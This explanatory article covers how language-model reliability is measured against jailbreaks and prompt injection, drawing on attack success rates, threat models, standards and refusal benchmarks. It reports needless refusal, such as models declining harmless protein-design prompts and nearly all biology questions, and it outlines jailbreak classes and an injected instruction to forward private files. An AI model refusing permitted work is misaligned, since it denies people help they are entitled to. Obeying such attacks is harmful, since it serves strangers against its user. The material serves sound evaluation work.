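# What counts as a reliable language model under adversarial prompting

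## What is adversarial prompting, and how is a model tested against it?

Adversarial prompting means giving a language model input written to make it behave in a way that its developer or operator has ruled out. The input may be a forbidden request in disguise, or a line hidden in a web page that diverts an assistant from its user's task. Companies, public institutes and academic groups test models against such input, and many treat the results as evidence of whether a model is reliable. They don't all define reliability the same way, but most start from the same kind of test and the same basic measure, the attack success rate.

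### How a model produces an answer

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it could add. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, the paper behind a jailbreak test from the industry association MLCommons, write the probability of a whole answer as a product. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, it is

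p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

A refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request are both strings of tokens, each with some probability. Training can make the compliant answer very unlikely but does not ordinarily reduce its probability to zero.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probability distribution before a token is drawn. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose only two tokens can start a reply, and at T = 1 the token that opens a refusal has a probability of 90 percent and the token that opens a compliant answer has 10 percent. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 98.8 and 1.2 percent, and at T = 2 they become 75 and 25 percent. Every later token depends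 on the earlier ones, so drawing the compliant opening by chance can lead the model to comply in the rest of the answer.

At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often does not. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces the variation mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. A server that processes many users' requests together may add in a different order depending on the size of the batch, which no user controls. A tiny difference can then change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Testers cannot set T = 0 on some models. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.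 The documentation of LiteLLM, a similar tool, lists any non-default temperature as an error for Claude Fable 5.1.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much refusals vary between runs by putting 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), twenty times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A separate language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got replies with different labels over the twenty runs. The share was 13 to 24 percent at T = 1 alone and 5 to 12 percent at T = 0, though some of the variation at T = 0 came from the labelling and not from the models. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm, which fits the idea that models are least consistent where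 the rule is unclear.

When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of wavering requests fell from the headline 24.9 percent to 11.4 percent, so more than half of the wavering requests never drew a fully compliant answer. Larger models may also waver less, but Larsen did not test any. Still, a tester who asks once and sees a refusal has seen only one of the responses the model might give.

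### Safeguards, and the difference between a model and a system

A safeguard is any measure that stops harmful output. In refusal training, developers train the model further on examples of declining harmful requests, which makes refusals more likely. Filters work outside the model. An input filter screens the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter screens the answer before it reaches the user. Monitors watch for signs of an attack while the system runs. Some read the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, because these can differ between ordinary and adversarial prompts. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, catalogues all of these safeguards, along with the standing safety instructions that operators often place before the user's text.

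A bare model is the trained network alone, such as an open model that someone downloads and runs without additions. A deployed system, such as a commercial chatbot, is the network together with its standing instructions, filters, monitors and settings. Test results for one do not carry over to the other. An output filter may block an answer that the bare model would give, and a model with good refusal training may be part of a product whose other components are vulnerable to attack. Outsiders often cannot tell what they are testing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies update their systems without announcing it, so two testers a month apart may have examined different systems under the same name.

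A system that refuses everything is safe but useless, so a needless refusal also counts as a failure. Hong and colleagues tested nine defences against twenty attacks on eleven models and found that a defence could reduce harmful output while worsening the answers to ordinary tasks. In some cases, a defence turned a previously safe answer into a harmful one.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The closest thing to an official definition is in a draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). It is a proposed amendment on generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard kept by the two main international standards bodies. Voting closed in November 2025, and the European version is planned for publication in March 2027. The relevant passage, reproduced by Goel and colleagues, defines a prompt injection attack as one that relies on the contents of an input to get around the limits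 designed into a system. When a user supplies that input, the attack is usually called jailbreaking. The passage ends: "Jailbreaks cannot be prevented entirely, but their occurrence and consequences can be reduced."

That sentence rules out the simplest standard for reliability, which is that no prompt can break the model. The remaining standards depend on how often a model fails and under what conditions.

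It is clearer to separate jailbreaks from prompt injections by who wrote the adversarial text. In a jailbreak, the user's own prompt gets the model to produce what its safety rules forbid. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the output of another program, and the user may be the victim. An assistant that obeys a hidden instruction to forward private files is doing a stranger's task instead of its user's, even though it has broken no rule about weapons or drugs.

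Goel and colleagues divide jailbreaks into three classes. Template attacks surround a request with ready-made text, often a fictional scenario or a claim of special authority. Encoding attacks change the form of the request, for example by putting it in cipher or translating it into a language that safety training covers poorly. Optimization attacks search mathematically for the string of tokens that makes a harmful answer most probable. The survey by Hong and colleagues adds attacks that split a request into harmless-looking parts, attacks that escalate over a long conversation, and attacks that a second language model writes and improves. In the formula above, nearly all of these attacks change x so that probability moves from the refusal to the compliant answer.

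### One evaluation, step by step

The MLCommons test is a convenient example because Goel and colleagues set out each stage. The testers begin with 1,200 harmful requests spread over twelve categories of hazard. They send each request to the model in plain form and store the reply. This first run gives a baseline, without which nobody could tell an attack that worked from a request the model would have answered anyway. Next, a program rewrites every request with several known attacks, and the testers send those versions as well. A judge then receives each reply together with the original request and returns one of two verdicts, violating or non-violating. Finally the testers add up the verdicts and compare the two runs. (MLCommons goes on to convert the scores into grades; of 39 systems in its published results, MLCommons reports, none did better under attack than without it.)

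The judge may be a person or a program. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual kinds of automatic judge. A keyword judge searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. A model judge is a second language model that classifies the attack as a success or failure based on the request and the reply. Both kinds make mistakes, which directly affect the test result.

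That result is the attack success rate, n/m, where n is the number of successes and m the number of things counted. Much depends on what those things are. Take a test with five harmful requests and four attacks, and one reply to each combination:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D | Any success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | refused | refused | refused | refused | no |
| Request 2 | refused | complied | refused | refused | yes |
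| Request 3 | refused | refused | refused | refused | no |
| Request 4 | complied | complied | refused | complied | yes |
| Request 5 | refused | refused | refused | complied | yes |

The attacker succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, a rate of 25 percent. At least one attack worked on 3 of the 5 requests, a rate of 60 percent. A tester who reports only the most successful single attack would write 40 percent, since attacks B and D each worked on two of the five requests. All three figures are correct and come from the same replies. The rate by attempt describes how an average attack performs, but the rate by request is closer to what worries a developer, because an attacker who wants one particular answer needs only one of the four attacks to work.

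In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that a published "attack success rate" is usually the share of requests on which the attacker got what he wanted, not the share of attacks that succeeded, and that the rules for counting vary from study to study. They examine one published comparison in which a new attack scored 89 percent on a Llama 2 model and an established rival scored 31 percent. For the new attack, the experimenters drew 392 replies to each request, had a scoring program pick the most promising one, and sent that to the judge. For the rival, they drew only one reply. The new attack may well be better, but the gap between the scores can't establish that because they were counted in different ways.

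Hong and colleagues argue from their experiments that a success rate describes a whole configuration of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge, and loses its meaning when quoted as a property of the attack or the model alone. That seems right, and it means a percentage in a press release is hard to interpret without those details.

### Who the attacker is

To interpret the number, a reader also needs to know what kind of attacker the test represents, which the configuration does not include. Security researchers describe the attacker's access, skill, budget and goal in a threat model.

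An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. Gray-box access adds some extra signal, such as token probabilities, and white-box access lets the attacker compute directly with the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it. Attackers also differ in skill, since some can only copy published attacks while others can invent new ones, and in their budget of queries, time and money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker may want a single forbidden answer or a universal jailbreak, which is one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks are much harder to find and do far more damage once they circulate.

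Chouldechova and colleagues formalize the idea as a threat model with three parts: a criterion s that determines whether a reply to a given request counts as a success, a distribution D of harmful requests, and a set of conditions C covering the attacker's resources, information and constraints. The goal is to measure the probability of success under s for a request drawn from D, given C. A real test only estimates this probability, using a finite list of requests instead of D and a fallible judge instead of s.

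In older research on image classifiers, C was easy to write down. Typically, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Rando and colleagues note that work on language models almost always lets the attacker type anything. The only limits left are then on the attacker rather than the input, and a test that does not state them does not fully specify its conditions.

Tests also differ in whether the attacker is allowed to learn from the model's replies. In a static test, the attacks are fixed before the test begins. The MLCommons test is static, since it uses attacks that are already public and widely known. This makes it easy to repeat and fair, because every model faces the same attacks. However, a developer can train a model against those attacks, so a good score may reflect little more than that training.

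Adaptive attacks change in response to the model's replies. A person reads the refusal, guesses which safeguard produced it, and rewrites the prompt. Automated versions use either a search program that scores each reply and keeps the most promising variants, or a second language model as the attacker. Adaptive testing takes more resources and is harder to standardise, since its outcome depends on the attacker's skill. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people working by hand still found worse failures than automated methods did, and that the original evaluations of several defences had overestimated their robustness.

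## What do evaluators mean when they call a model reliable?

Engineers, standards bodies and security researchers use "reliable" for different properties, and a model can have one without the others. A model with an attack success rate of 5 percent may therefore be reliable in one sense but not in another. The engineering sense is the oldest, and most of the others build on it or leave out part of it.

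### The engineering definition

The standards bodies ISO and IEC define reliability as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions" (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes reliability as the goal that a system operate correctly overall under expected use, over a given period that can include its whole lifetime.

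Engineers measure reliability as a probability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, gives the classical definition as the probability that a system does its intended job without failure over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. For a language model, the period is often a number of requests, because a chatbot can't fail while it is idle.

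Rabanser and colleagues point out that calculating this probability requires a definition of failure, an operational profile, and a bounded set of operating conditions. A failure is any departure from correct service. An operational profile is the mix of requests the system receives in use and how often each kind occurs. All three are easy to specify for a lift. A car that stops between floors has failed, the building's records show how many trips it makes and with what loads, and the manufacturer states the weight limit and the voltage.

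The operational profile matters more than it may seem to. Suppose requests come in k kinds, and kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the traffic and fails with probability fᵢ. The chance that a request picked at random fails is then

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ,

and the reliability for one request is one minus that sum. Take a chatbot that fails on 0.1 percent of ordinary questions and 20 percent of attacks. If attacks are 1 percent of its traffic, it fails on about 0.3 percent of all requests. If attacks rise to 10 percent, it fails on about 2.1 percent, seven times as often, although nobody has changed the chatbot.

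Computer scientists treat reliability as one part of a broader quality, dependability. In the standard account, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues define a dependable system as one whose service people are justified in trusting. Its attributes are availability (the system is ready to give correct service), reliability (it keeps giving correct service), safety (it causes no catastrophe), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and maintainability (engineers can repair and modify it). They define security as availability, integrity and confidentiality, which leaves out reliability. However, they include deliberate attacks among the causes of failure, so a wrong answer counts against reliability whether a bug or an attacker produced it.

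### Where standards and law put attacks

NIST instead lists "valid and reliable" as the first characteristic of trustworthy AI and the base for the others, with "secure and resilient" as a separate characteristic. It places accuracy and robustness under validity and reliability, again with ISO/IEC definitions. Accuracy is the closeness of results to true or accepted values, and robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances." Security covers inputs designed to fool a model, corrupted training data and the theft of models, and resilience extends to adversarial use.

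Under this arrangement a jailbreak looks like a security problem rather than a reliability problem, but NIST ties reliability to the conditions of expected use, and anyone who puts a chatbot on the public internet should expect attacks. Evaluators who count those attacks as part of expected use have to include them in the operational profile. Those who take "expected use" to mean the use the developer intended can leave them out, and will report a better figure for the same system.

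The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those references concerns the definition of reliability. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The 2023 wording remains the one to cite until NIST adopts a final text.

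European law also separates attacks from other causes of failure. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must ensure that these systems have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle." Reliability is not one of the listed requirements, but consistent performance is close to the ISO/IEC definition of it.

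In Article 15, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resilience to unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, for example with manipulated training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. Prompt injection fits this definition of cybersecurity well because an outsider plants the instructions, but jailbreaking fits it less well because the attacker is usually an authorised user. Article 15 requires providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC likewise cover accuracy and robustness in one draft standard supporting the Act and cybersecurity in another.

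### Reliability in security testing

Security researchers often skip these distinctions and call a model reliable if it withstands attack. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests thirteen models with 1,525 harmful questions and ten jailbreak methods. It uses "robustness", "resilience" and "reliability" almost interchangeably. It treats a model as reliable if it resists the jailbreaks, keeps its replies free of toxic language and writes well, as measured by fluency and grammatical errors. The paper combines these measurements into one score.

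This sense of reliability includes no period of use or operational profile. Chen and colleagues also removed harmless questions from their set, so their test cannot show whether a model answers the questions it should. It is also odd to include writing quality, because fluent, grammatical prose, though good in ordinary use, makes a harmful answer easier to follow once a jailbreak has worked.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) borrows from the accelerated stress tests that manufacturers run on hardware. Broadwater fixes the model, the prompt and the temperature, and treats each response as an independent trial with the same probability p of containing a safety failure. Reliability is 1 − p. The tester estimates p by sending the prompt many times and dividing the number of failures by the number of responses, so 3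 failures in 100 responses give an estimated reliability of 97 percent.

Broadwater's definition replaces the time interval in the ISO/IEC definition with a single response and counts only safety failures. It specifies the operating conditions exactly but lacks an operational profile. The main set of about 225 prompts has five from each category of risk, so a kind of request that users almost never send weighs as much as a common one. Broadwater also excludes attackers who adapt, arguing that a few hand-picked attacks reveal the worst case but give no failure frequency that testers can compare across models. That is reasonable for a measurement, but a model can be 99 percent reliable in this sense and still fail against a determined person within an hour.

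In the MLCommons paper, Goel and colleagues connect attacks to reliability more cautiously, writing that a system susceptible to jailbreaks "may be unreliable in deployment due to the risk of being compromised." They measure susceptibility with a Resilience Gap, which is the share of safe replies in the baseline run minus the share under attack, and suggest that an organisation set a maximum gap for each hazard before it releases a system.

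The gap measures how much an attack changes a system's behaviour, not how safe that behaviour is. A system that falls from 95 to 70 percent safe replies has a gap of 25 points. Another that falls from 60 to 58 percent has a gap of only 2 points, although it gives more unsafe replies both before and during the attack. Readers therefore need the grades for both runs as well as the gap, and Goel and colleagues report them all.

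### Unreliable without an attacker

In each of these security tests, the model faces requests it should refuse. In March 2026, five Princeton researchers, four of whom also worked on the study by Rabanser and colleagues, argued that an AI system can be a security problem even when nobody is trying to misuse it. They were responding to a request for advice on the security of AI agents from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by browsing the web, changing a database or issuing a payment.

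The center's request named three sources of risk: adversarial attacks, backdoors planted in a model, and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concentrates on the third. Its main example is an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. The researchers call this a vulnerability because the airline is not enforcing its own policy and access controls consistently, and they say it also exposes the airline to legal claims.

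The refund case is hypothetical, but the researchers also cite real ones. New York City's official chatbot gave ten journalists different and incorrect answers to the same question. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. The researchers also tested fourteen models and found that greater capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

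Evaluators describe three weaknesses besides inconsistency. Agents may fail when a user rewords a request without changing its meaning. They often cannot tell which tasks they will get wrong, so they do not hand those tasks to a person. Their errors range from a badly formatted answer to a deleted database, and an ordinary success rate does not show how serious they are. When several agents use one another's output, one may build on another's mistake.

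Reliability and security are hard to separate in practice. If an agent enforces a refund rule only two times in five, a customer can get past it by asking again, without a jailbreak and perhaps without intending to cheat. A critic could fairly object to the terminology, because calling this a security failure stretches the word "security" to cover every kind of malfunction. In the scheme of Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, an agent that wrongly approves a refund has a reliability failure, and the critic would see no benefit in renaming it.

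The researchers want testers to run each task several times, vary the wording, simulate faults in the surrounding software and compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. They also want organisations to set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves a trial environment, with stricter ones for an agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant. The standard also depends on whether anyone checks the work. The researchers think an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful to someone who reviews everything it produces, but is unacceptable when its output takes effect without review.

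### Carrying the engineering definition over to agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton argue that reliability needs measuring in its own right. They do not apply the classical definition, which would mean calculating a probability, because each of the three things the calculation requires is missing or unclear for an AI agent.

Failure is ambiguous because an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nothing goes wrong, but an impostor who guessed a reference could have used the same shortcut. Whether a tester records a success or a failure depends on whether they look only at the outcome or also check the procedure. A result can also look acceptable but break a constraint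 that nobody had written down.

The operational profile is open-ended because an agent may encounter any web page, any tool and any instruction a person can phrase, and its designers cannot list these in advance. Without a fixed distribution of requests, the shares w₁ to wₖ in the formula above have no values, so evaluators cannot calculate the sum.

Operating conditions also change, because the agent's output varies from run to run and the software, data and user behaviour around it drift over time.

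Rabanser and colleagues respond with what they call a working operationalization, a set of quantities that testers can compute now, and say explicitly that it does not redefine reliability. The quantities fall under four headings that recur in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and other safety-critical fields. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with faults and changes of wording. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks the constraints set for it and how much harm follows. They leave out availability and maintainability because these depend mostly on the servers and software that run a model, not on how the agent behaves.

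Rabanser and colleagues take software engineering as their precedent. Engineers counted defects and estimated failure rates before the field had its current formal models, and they think agents are at a similar stage. They still consider formal work necessary. Because modern safety standards set target probabilities for dangerous failures and require explicit operating conditions, they argue for developing the same for agents while measurement continues. Peer reviewers also raised the question of what the study had defined. In response, Rabanser and colleagues considered a title that emphasised measurement, but they kept the original because others had already cited the study under it.

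The argument for starting early is sound for some purposes. Repeated trials can show that one agent is more consistent than another on the same tasks, and a developer can act on that without knowing the full range of requests the agent will receive. But the trials can't establish the probability that the agent will fail in use, which the engineering definition requires and an insurer or a regulator would want to know.

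Attackers make the gap wider, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude them from their measurements. In ordinary engineering, the requests a system receives do not depend on where its faults lie. But attackers choose prompts that are likely to make the model fail, so the operational profile depends on the model's flaws and changes when the developer fixes one and attackers try something else.

### One assistant, several verdicts

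An invented example shows how much the senses of "reliable" can differ. An airline's assistant receives 100,000 requests in a month: 99,900 ordinary ones and 100 jailbreak attempts. It mishandles 100 of the ordinary requests and complies with 40 of the jailbreak attempts. When a tester sends the forbidden requests without a jailbreak, 98 percent of the assistant's replies are safe. Its handling of one borderline refund varies as in the Princeton example. The last column shows the results for a second assistant that politely refuses every request.

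| Sense of "reliable" | First assistant | Assistant that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering definition: share of all requests handled as required | 99.86% | 0.1% |
| Broadwater's definition, averaged over the jailbreak prompts | 60% | 100% |
| Resilience Gap of Goel and colleagues (smaller is better) | 38 points | 0 points |
| Consistency: the same refund request, five times | 3 approvals, 2 denials | 5 refusals |

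By the engineering definition, the first assistant is highly reliable and the second is worthless. On the other three measures, the second assistant gets a perfect result and ranks above the first. The airline would choose the first, but whether it could rely on that assistant depends on what the 40 successful attackers obtained. If each of them got an undeserved refund, the airline could treat the loss much as it treats the 100 ordinary mistakes. If one of them got other passengers' records, the 99.86 percent figure would be a poor measure of the damage.

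## How does reliability differ from accuracy and from robustness?

Accuracy, reliability and adversarial robustness all summarise p(x), the probability that a model fails on prompt x, but they differ in which prompts they cover and how they combine the values of p(x). A model fails on an ordinary question if it answers wrongly or refuses needlessly, and on a forbidden request if it complies.

| Quantity | Formula | Prompts it covers |
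|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 − [p(x₁) + … + p(xₙ)] / n | The n questions in a test set, all counted equally |
| Reliability for one request | 1 − the sum of w(x)p(x) | Everything the system receives, with each prompt weighted by its share w(x) of the traffic |
| Adversarial robustness | 1 − the largest p(x) | The prompts an attacker may use |

A model's accuracy on a test set equals its reliability on a single request if the test set has the same mix of questions as the requests the model receives in use. NIST similarly recommends pairing every accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents expected use. A benchmark of difficult exam questions does not have that mix, so a model's score on it may be far above or far below its reliability in a particular job.

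An average gives almost no information about the worst case. Suppose users send a million different prompts equally often, and a model fails every time on one of them and never on the rest. Its reliability is 99.9999 percent, but if an attacker is allowed to use that one prompt, its adversarial robustness is zero. Testers can try only some of the available prompts and may miss a worse one, so measured robustness is an upper limit on true robustness. The attack success rate per attempt is also an average, so one minus that rate is usually higher than adversarial robustness.

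Two models can also have the same accuracy but fail in very different ways. Suppose one model always fails on 20 questions in a test of 100 and never on the other 80, while another fails on each question one time in five. Both have an accuracy of 80 percent. A developer would probably prefer the first model, because someone can find the 20 questions and either repair the model or send the questions to a person. An attacker would prefer it too, since a prompt that works once will work every time. If the attacker may use any of the 100 questions, the first model's adversarial robustness is zero, and the second's is 80 percent if the attacker gets only one try.

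### Stability under small changes

Researchers also use "robustness" for a milder property, that a small change to a prompt should make only a small difference to the reply. Maloyan's doctoral thesis on variations in a model's input, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), gives this property its own formula, R_stab. Maloyan treats the property as a form of robustness, but calling it "stability" makes the difference easier to see.

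To calculate R_stab, a tester takes a prompt x and the reply the model gives at temperature zero. At each token of that reply, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the next token after the original prompt with those it assigns after a slightly altered prompt x′. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they have no possible token in common. Averaging it over the reply gives a difference D(x, x′). The tester then finds the altered prompt with the largest difference, subtracts that difference from one, and averages the result over many original prompts:

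R_stab = average over x of [1 − the largest D(x, x′) for any x′ close to x].

"Close" also needs a definition. It can mean that the two prompts differ by only a few replaced, added or deleted tokens, or that they have nearly the same meaning according to a program that compares texts.

R_stab therefore uses the worst small change to each prompt, then averages over prompts. Maloyan's measure of adversarial robustness uses the worst attack, where an attack is a rule for rewriting requests. An attack's risk is the share of rewritten requests that produce a forbidden output, multiplied by the severity of the result. Adversarial robustness is one minus the largest such risk. This differs slightly from one minus the largest p(x) because it averages over the requests that the attacker rewrites, and it comes closer to measuring resistance to a universal jailbreak.

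The main difference is that R_stab is computed by comparing a model's answers with each other, not with the correct answer. A model is perfectly stable if it gives the same wrong answer however the user phrases the question, or if it always refuses in the same words. But a model that begins its answer with "Yes" for one phrasing and "Correct" for another gets a lower stability score even though it hasn't failed.

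Stability does give some protection. For systems that return a decision, such as approve or deny, Maloyan defines R_class as the share of inputs on which no small change alters the decision. If V is the rate at which attacks produce an undesirable decision, then

V ≤ 1 − R_class.

The proof assumes that the system makes no undesirable decisions on unaltered inputs and that attackers make only small changes. An attack can then succeed only if a small change to an input changes the system's decision, and R_class already counts such inputs as unstable. If 97 percent of inputs are stable, such attacks can succeed at most 3 percent of the time. If the system also makes undesirable decisions on 1 percent of unaltered inputs, the limit rises to 4 percent.

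The theorem does not apply to jailbreaks or prompt injections, because they often add whole paragraphs rather than making small changes. Maloyan proposes only a curve fitted to observed attacks of this kind, with no guarantee that it holds for new ones. A stable model may therefore handle typing errors and synonyms and still be easy to jailbreak.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness as the ability to maintain "performance, consistency, and reliability" across many kinds of prompt. That makes reliability a part of robustness, whereas NIST places robustness under validity and reliability. The survey's formula adds a model's errors on the original inputs, its errors on altered inputs, and the distance between the two, so a single score would mix accuracy with stability. Anyone who reads that a model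 is "robust" therefore needs to know which altered prompts the testers used, whether they reported the average or the worst result, and whether they compared the replies with correct answers or only with each other.

### How hostile traffic changes the ranking

NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, and a buyer may have to choose between a model that is better at ordinary work and one that resists attacks better. Suppose model X fails on 0.01 percent of ordinary requests and 40 percent of hostile ones, while model Y fails on 1 percent of ordinary requests and 2 percent of hostile ones. Let q be the share of requests that are hostile. The overall failure rates are

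X: 0.0001(1 − q) + 0.40q

Y: 0.01(1 − q) + 0.02q.

The two models are equally reliable when these are equal. Moving the ordinary requests to one side and the hostile ones to the other gives

0.0099(1 − q) = 0.38q

0.0099 = 0.3899q

q ≈ 0.0254.

X fails less often than Y until hostile requests reach about 2.5 percent of traffic, and more often after that.

| Hostile share of traffic | X's failure rate | Y's failure rate | More reliable model |
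|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 1.00% | X |
| 1% | 0.41% | 1.01% | X |
| 2.54% | 1.03% | 1.03% | Equal |
| 10% | 4.01% | 1.10% | Y |

On a test set of ordinary requests, X has an accuracy of 99.99 percent and Y has 99 percent. If every hostile prompt is equally likely to work, X's adversarial robustness is 60 percent and Y's is 98 percent. The reliability ranking, unlike these two comparisons, depends on q, so nobody can say which model is more reliable without knowing where it will run. X would suit an internal tool that only a few trusted employees can reach, and Y might be the better choice for a public chatbot.

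The calculation counts all failures equally, which is often unrealistic. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the 0.38 in the equation becomes 38, and the two models' expected damage is equal at q ≈ 0.00026, or about one hostile request in 3,800. Above that share, X is the worse choice. The share of hostile requests may also rise once attackers learn how often attacks on X succeed.

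### Needless refusal

A model that refuses everything, like the second assistant in the airline example, can't be jailbroken. Its p(x) is 0 on every forbidden request and 1 on every permitted one, so its reliability equals the share of its traffic that it should refuse, which is close to zero for most products.

Real models refuse far less than that, but how much less depends heavily on the questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tests of needless refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones on the surface. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Its developers examined 32 models and found that those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

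XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, has become easy for models from mid-2026. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed on it. The models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of the XSTest prompts, but between 15.2 and 45.2 percent of the prompts in FalseReject, a similar set. A developer could quote either range as its "needless refusal rate" and be correct for the prompts tested. On a harder version of OR-Bench, most of the refusals from Claude Opus 5 came from a filter run by Anthropic rather than the model, so training the model further would not remove them.

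Refusal rates can be much higher in specialist work. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set repeats the same task with three proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict official control. They sent each prompt five times to 19 models in May 2026, and the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. In a subset with twelve harmless prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 percent of the time.

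Weidener and colleagues point out that when a research program uses a language model to run several steps in sequence, one refusal ends the whole process. If a model needlessly refuses 5 percent of steps, independently each time, it will complete a ten-step process only about 60 percent of the time.

The overall refusal rate does not show whether a model refuses the right requests, so Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, the share of high-risk prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A model that refuses everything gets 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65 percent lower than earlier versions of Opus. It did not refuse more high-risk prompts than they did, so its additional refusals were of harmless ones.

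J is a better measure than the refusal rate, but it depends on which requests a model should refuse, which is debatable here. Designing a protein that attaches to a toxin can be a step towards a treatment, so some of the refusals that raise J may be needless. Because J is based on counts of refusals, it also misses partial help. Nine of the 18 leading models often answered high-risk prompts with warnings or omissions.

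Claude Fable 5, also released in 2026, has produced both reassuring and alarming figures. When its safety filters stop it from answering, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such fallback. But the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The two findings are compatible. If 3 percent of sessions concern biology or cybersecurity and the filters block all of them, 97 percent of sessions still involve no fallback, but a biologist may not get any answers from Fable 5.

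The same tests show that a model's reliability score depends on what counts as a failure. Vals AI published two sets of scores, accepting the older model's answers in one and counting every refusal as a failure in the other. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks to the older model on about 8 percent of its tasks and included those answers in its results. A customer who only wants the job done can reasonably accept the older model's answers, but counting refusals as failures makes sense when comparing the models themselves.

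Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model, and that Fable 5 has very low rates on topics related to the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Those topics make sense for a general chatbot, but a laboratory would have to test a model on the kinds of questions it asks.

### The Princeton study of agents

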